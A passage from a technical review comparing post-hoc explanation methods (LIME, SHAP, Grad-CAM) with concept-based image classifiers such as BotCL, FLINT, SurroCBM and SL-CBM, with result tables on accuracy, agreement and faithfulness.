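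Scoring against the correct class also penalizes faithful explanations when the network is wrong. If a network mistakes a wolf for a dog because of its collar, a heat map that marks the collar is faithful, but keeping only the collar reproduces the mistake and lowers the map's score. An explanation that always reproduced the network's answers would score only 65.1% on ImageNet, the same as the network.

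By contrast, concepts that merely duplicate the class labels give high accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues used ten concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and observed that each concept corresponded to features of a single class. If one concept means roughly "cat" and another "frog", high accuracy is unsurprising.

Setting the strongest concepts to zero and predicting the class from the rest reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.5% to 34.4% on birds. This shows that the second branch relies on those concepts, but not that the network's own prediction does, because that prediction comes from the other branch.

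*SMILE* (2026) makes a closer comparison, testing LIME and SHAP on a medical model against a second model that has the same encoders plus a built-in explainer. All three methods mark image regions instead of naming concepts. On a CT dataset, keeping only the marked regions reduced the model's confidence in its prediction by an average of 30.2% for the built-in explainer, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. The built-in explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly, scoring 0.22, compared with 0.48 for LIME and 0.37 for SHAP.

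This test measures how the model's own prediction changes, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for reproducing the model's mistakes. But the built-in explainer was trained together with its model, which may have made that model better at handling partial images. Even the best method left out regions that mattered.

### BotCL against clustering and heat maps

Wang and colleagues compared BotCL, which classifies images through learned concepts, with three ways of finding concepts in existing network features. ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar ones, k-means groups similar features, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which features vary most. The researchers trained classifiers on the concepts from k-means and PCA, but ACE only explains and doesn't classify.

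The table gives the results on the artificial shapes, using the same scores for completeness, purity and distinctiveness as before.

| Method | M | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.08 | – |
| K-means | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 65.2 |
| PCA | 5 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 57.1 |
| BotCL | 5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 83.5 |
| ACE | 15 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.15 | – |
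| K-means | 15 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 15 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 64.5 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 99.8 |

With 15 concepts, BotCL scored best on every measure except purity, where k-means was nearly perfect. With five concepts, BotCL led only on accuracy. If someone wants each concept to stand for one shape, clustering after training may be the better choice.

On photographs, K-means concepts were much less accurate than BotCL, reaching 6.3% on birds and 42.7% on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% and 79.5%. Part of this difference may come from how Wang and colleagues converted the features into concept values. As in BotCL, they added up a concept's values over all 49 squares of the image and applied tanh. For PCA, an average similarity of only 0.1 per square gives a sum of 4.9 and a concept value of 0.9999. An average of 0.2 gives almost exactly 1, so the classifier receives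 nearly the same value for both images. Unlike PCA, BotCL can adjust its concepts during training to avoid this.

*Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* compares BotCL with LIME and five methods from the Grad-CAM family. To get one heat map per image, Wang and colleagues added up BotCL's attention maps, weighted by each concept's weight for the correct class. They used four measures:

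- insertion adds pixels to a blank image, most important first, and measures how quickly the model becomes confident;
- deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly confidence falls;
- stability measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly;
- infidelity measures how badly the map predicts the effect of a larger disturbance.

Higher values are better for insertion, and lower values are better for the other three. The table gives results for birds and includes two later variants of Grad-CAM.

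| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Stability | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.664 | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.150 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.712 | 0.110 | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.731 | 0.099 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Score-CAM | 0.725 | 0.102 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| BotCL | 0.718 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.051 |

BotCL had the best stability and infidelity scores on both birds and ImageNet. On insertion and deletion, it came third of seven on birds and fourth on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that BotCL needs to detect several concepts before it becomes confident, which requires more pixels.

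The heat maps explained an ordinary ResNet, while BotCL's map explained BotCL, so some of the differences may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. Combining BotCL's attention maps into one also hides which concept covers which region.

### FLINT: an interpreter beside the predictor

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), by Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, introduced FLINT, which trains two models together. The predictor is an ordinary neural network. The interpreter takes the outputs of some of the predictor's hidden layers, turns them into graded concepts, and predicts the class with a linear layer. Training encourages the interpreter to agree with the predictor and to use only a few concepts for each image, while varying them across images. As in Sarkar and colleagues' model, a decoder must reconstruct the image from the concepts.

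Parekh and colleagues also fitted the same kind of interpreter to networks they had already trained, which allows a direct comparison between learning an explanation alongside a model and adding one later. All figures are percentages. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and QuickDraw contains sketches.

| Images | Ordinary network, accuracy | FLINT predictor, accuracy | FLINT interpreter, accuracy | Agreement, trained together | Agreement, added later | Agreement, LIME |
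|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 31.5 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 76.3 |

Training the models together hardly affected the predictor's accuracy and made little difference to agreement on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, agreement was about four points higher than with an interpreter added later. But Parekh and colleagues had halved the weight on agreement when they trained the later interpreter, so the advantage may not come from joint training. They acknowledge that the comparison with LIME is unfair because FLINT has access to the predictor's hidden layers.

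Agreement also depends on the number of concepts. On MNIST, it was 87.4% with 4 concepts, 97.5% with 8 and 98.8% with 25. On QuickDraw, it was 19.5% with 4, 57.6% with 8 and 90.8% with 24. With only four concepts, each had to serve many classes, which made it harder to understand. Parekh and colleagues recommend using the smallest number of concepts beyond which agreement improves little.

Raising the interpreter's agreement with the classifier can make its explanations less useful. On QuickDraw, agreement rose from 78.0% to 96.0% when the interpreter took its input from the 16th convolutional layer instead of the 9th. But with input from the last block of layers, only one concept was active for each image and each concept belonged to a single class, so the concepts just duplicated the classifier's answer.

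An explanation may be most needed when the predictor and the interpreter disagree about an image. In QuickDraw, the predictor correctly identified three strange drawings of apples that the interpreter got wrong. Parekh and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a warning about the prediction. With more classes, this warning would appear often. On the 200 bird species, the interpreter agreed with the predictor 80.0% of the time, although the predictor's answer was among the interpreter's top five 96.7% of the time.

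People could often recognize what FLINT's concepts represented. Twenty participants, most with technical degrees, judged descriptions of ten QuickDraw concepts. They accepted correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected deliberately wrong ones 83.7% of the time. But they only had to check the researchers' descriptions, which is easier than writing their own.

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that FLINT can't guarantee faithfulness because the predictor and interpreter have different final layers. A user who needs that guarantee can discard the predictor's final layers and use the interpreter's answer instead. Accuracy would then be 3.6 points lower than the ordinary network's on Fashion-MNIST, less than one point lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and no lower on QuickDraw. The last step would be exact, but the interpreter's concepts would still be graded rather than true or false.

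### SurroCBM: learned concepts for a finished black box

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate classifiers that are already trained. The surrogate learns graded concepts from the images, selects the ones that matter for each classifier, and predicts that classifier's output with a decision tree. A person finds out what a concept means by changing its value and seeing how a decoder redraws the image.

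In the main experiment, each image contained three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. The surrogate had six concepts and imitated four classifiers. The last two columns show its accuracy in percent, which appears to mean how often it agreed with the classifier it was imitating.

| What the classifier predicts | Concepts used | Nodes in the tree | At first | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
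| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Whether the last two digits match | 2 | 8 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6 | 73.2 |

The extra training uses images from the surrogate's decoder, made by fixing the concepts that matter to the classifier and varying the others. The classifier's outputs on these images serve as new training labels, so this step requires only running the classifier.

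The explanations are simple when the task is simple. To tell whether a number is odd or even, one concept is enough because only the last digit matters. For the sum, the surrogate found three relevant concepts, but its answer still differed from the classifier's about a quarter of the time, even with a much larger tree. The original classifiers lose no accuracy, but a user can't rely on the explanation when the two models disagree.

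*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a checklist. Its method learns binary concepts for an already trained classifier and explains a prediction by listing which concepts are present and which are absent. Training favors concepts with a large causal effect on the classifier's output. Unlike a checklist, the explanation can use the absence of a concept as a reason for the prediction.

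Kůr and colleagues provide a mathematical limit on the error of one family of post-hoc methods. These methods turn a network's internal activity into concepts, then reconstruct the activity from those concepts. The scores they give to concepts explain the reconstructed model, whose output may differ from the original's. The difference satisfies

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where both errors are root mean squares and L is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change. With L = 5 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the output error is at most 0.5.

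A low error rate doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study methods that convert a finished network's features into named concepts and make predictions from them. They point out that random concepts can achieve competitive accuracy with these methods too. Labels from models that match images with text can also contain systematic errors, which make the concepts misleading. Their proposed measures assess faithfulness separately from accuracy and detected problems that accuracy missed.

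### What a user gains and gives up

The choice between a checklist and a post-hoc explanation depends partly on whether the user can replace the model. A laboratory that has already tested a classifier on thousands of patients can apply SHAP without repeating those tests, whereas switching to a checklist would mean training and testing a new model. LIME and SHAP also work when another company owns the model and provides only its outputs.

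| Approach | What makes the prediction | Effect on accuracy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM | the original model | none | the scores may misrepresent the model |
| SurroCBM | the original model | none | the surrogate may disagree, or agree for other reasons |
| FLINT, Sarkar and colleagues | a network trained with its explainer | small in FLINT's tests | the explainer may disagree, or agree for other reasons |
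| Checklist | the count of ticks | depends on the task | the ticks may not mean what they seem to |

Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that two models use the same features. Suppose the patients in a dataset who have low blood pressure are exactly those who breathe fast. A network that uses only blood pressure and a surrogate that uses only breathing could then agree on every patient. But the surrogate's explanation of the network would be wrong, and treating a patient's blood pressure could change the network's prediction without changing the surrogate's.

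This problem can't arise between a checklist's ticks and its answer, but the extractor could still have learned to tick "low blood pressure" in response to fast breathing. *FaCT* (2025) similarly criticizes both approaches, noting that models designed around concepts often provide unfaithful explanations, while post-hoc methods have to estimate the importance of concepts the model doesn't directly use.

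### Heat maps for the ticks themselves

People often use a heat map to find out which parts of an input led the model to tick a concept, as Makhija and colleagues did for ProbChecklist. Interpreting the checklist then depends on a post-hoc method, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. If the map for "has a horn" highlights the sky, either the model used the sky to tick that concept or the map is wrong.

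Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such maps in *SL-CBM*, using photographs in which people had outlined 18 attributes. They applied Grad-CAM to two existing kinds of concept model, PCBM and CSS, and compared the results with those of their own model, SL-CBM, which produces a map for each concept as part of its calculation. All three use named concepts instead of learned ones. The table shows how often each model identified the right concepts and how much of the highlighted area fell inside the correct outline, both as percentages. The area scores also take classification accuracy into account.

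| Model | Source of the maps | Concept accuracy | Highlighted area inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, transformer | Grad-CAM | 40.0 | 13.9 |
| CSS | Grad-CAM | 85.7 | 39.3 |
| SL-CBM | built in | 90.2 | 44.6 |

Even with built-in maps, more than half of the highlighted area was outside the outline. On a measure that also penalizes a map for missing parts of the attribute, CSS scored slightly higher than SL-CBM (17.1% compared with 16.2%), so built-in maps are not clearly better at locating concepts. A bad built-in map is still stronger evidence of a fault in the model than a bad post-hoc map, although SL-CBM's concept values also depend on a summary of the whole image that the maps don't show.

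Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones on the bird dataset. SL-CBM's predictions improved, while those of PCBM and CSS got worse. Correcting concepts can therefore reveal problems that a heat map would miss, but it requires labels, which learned concepts don't have.
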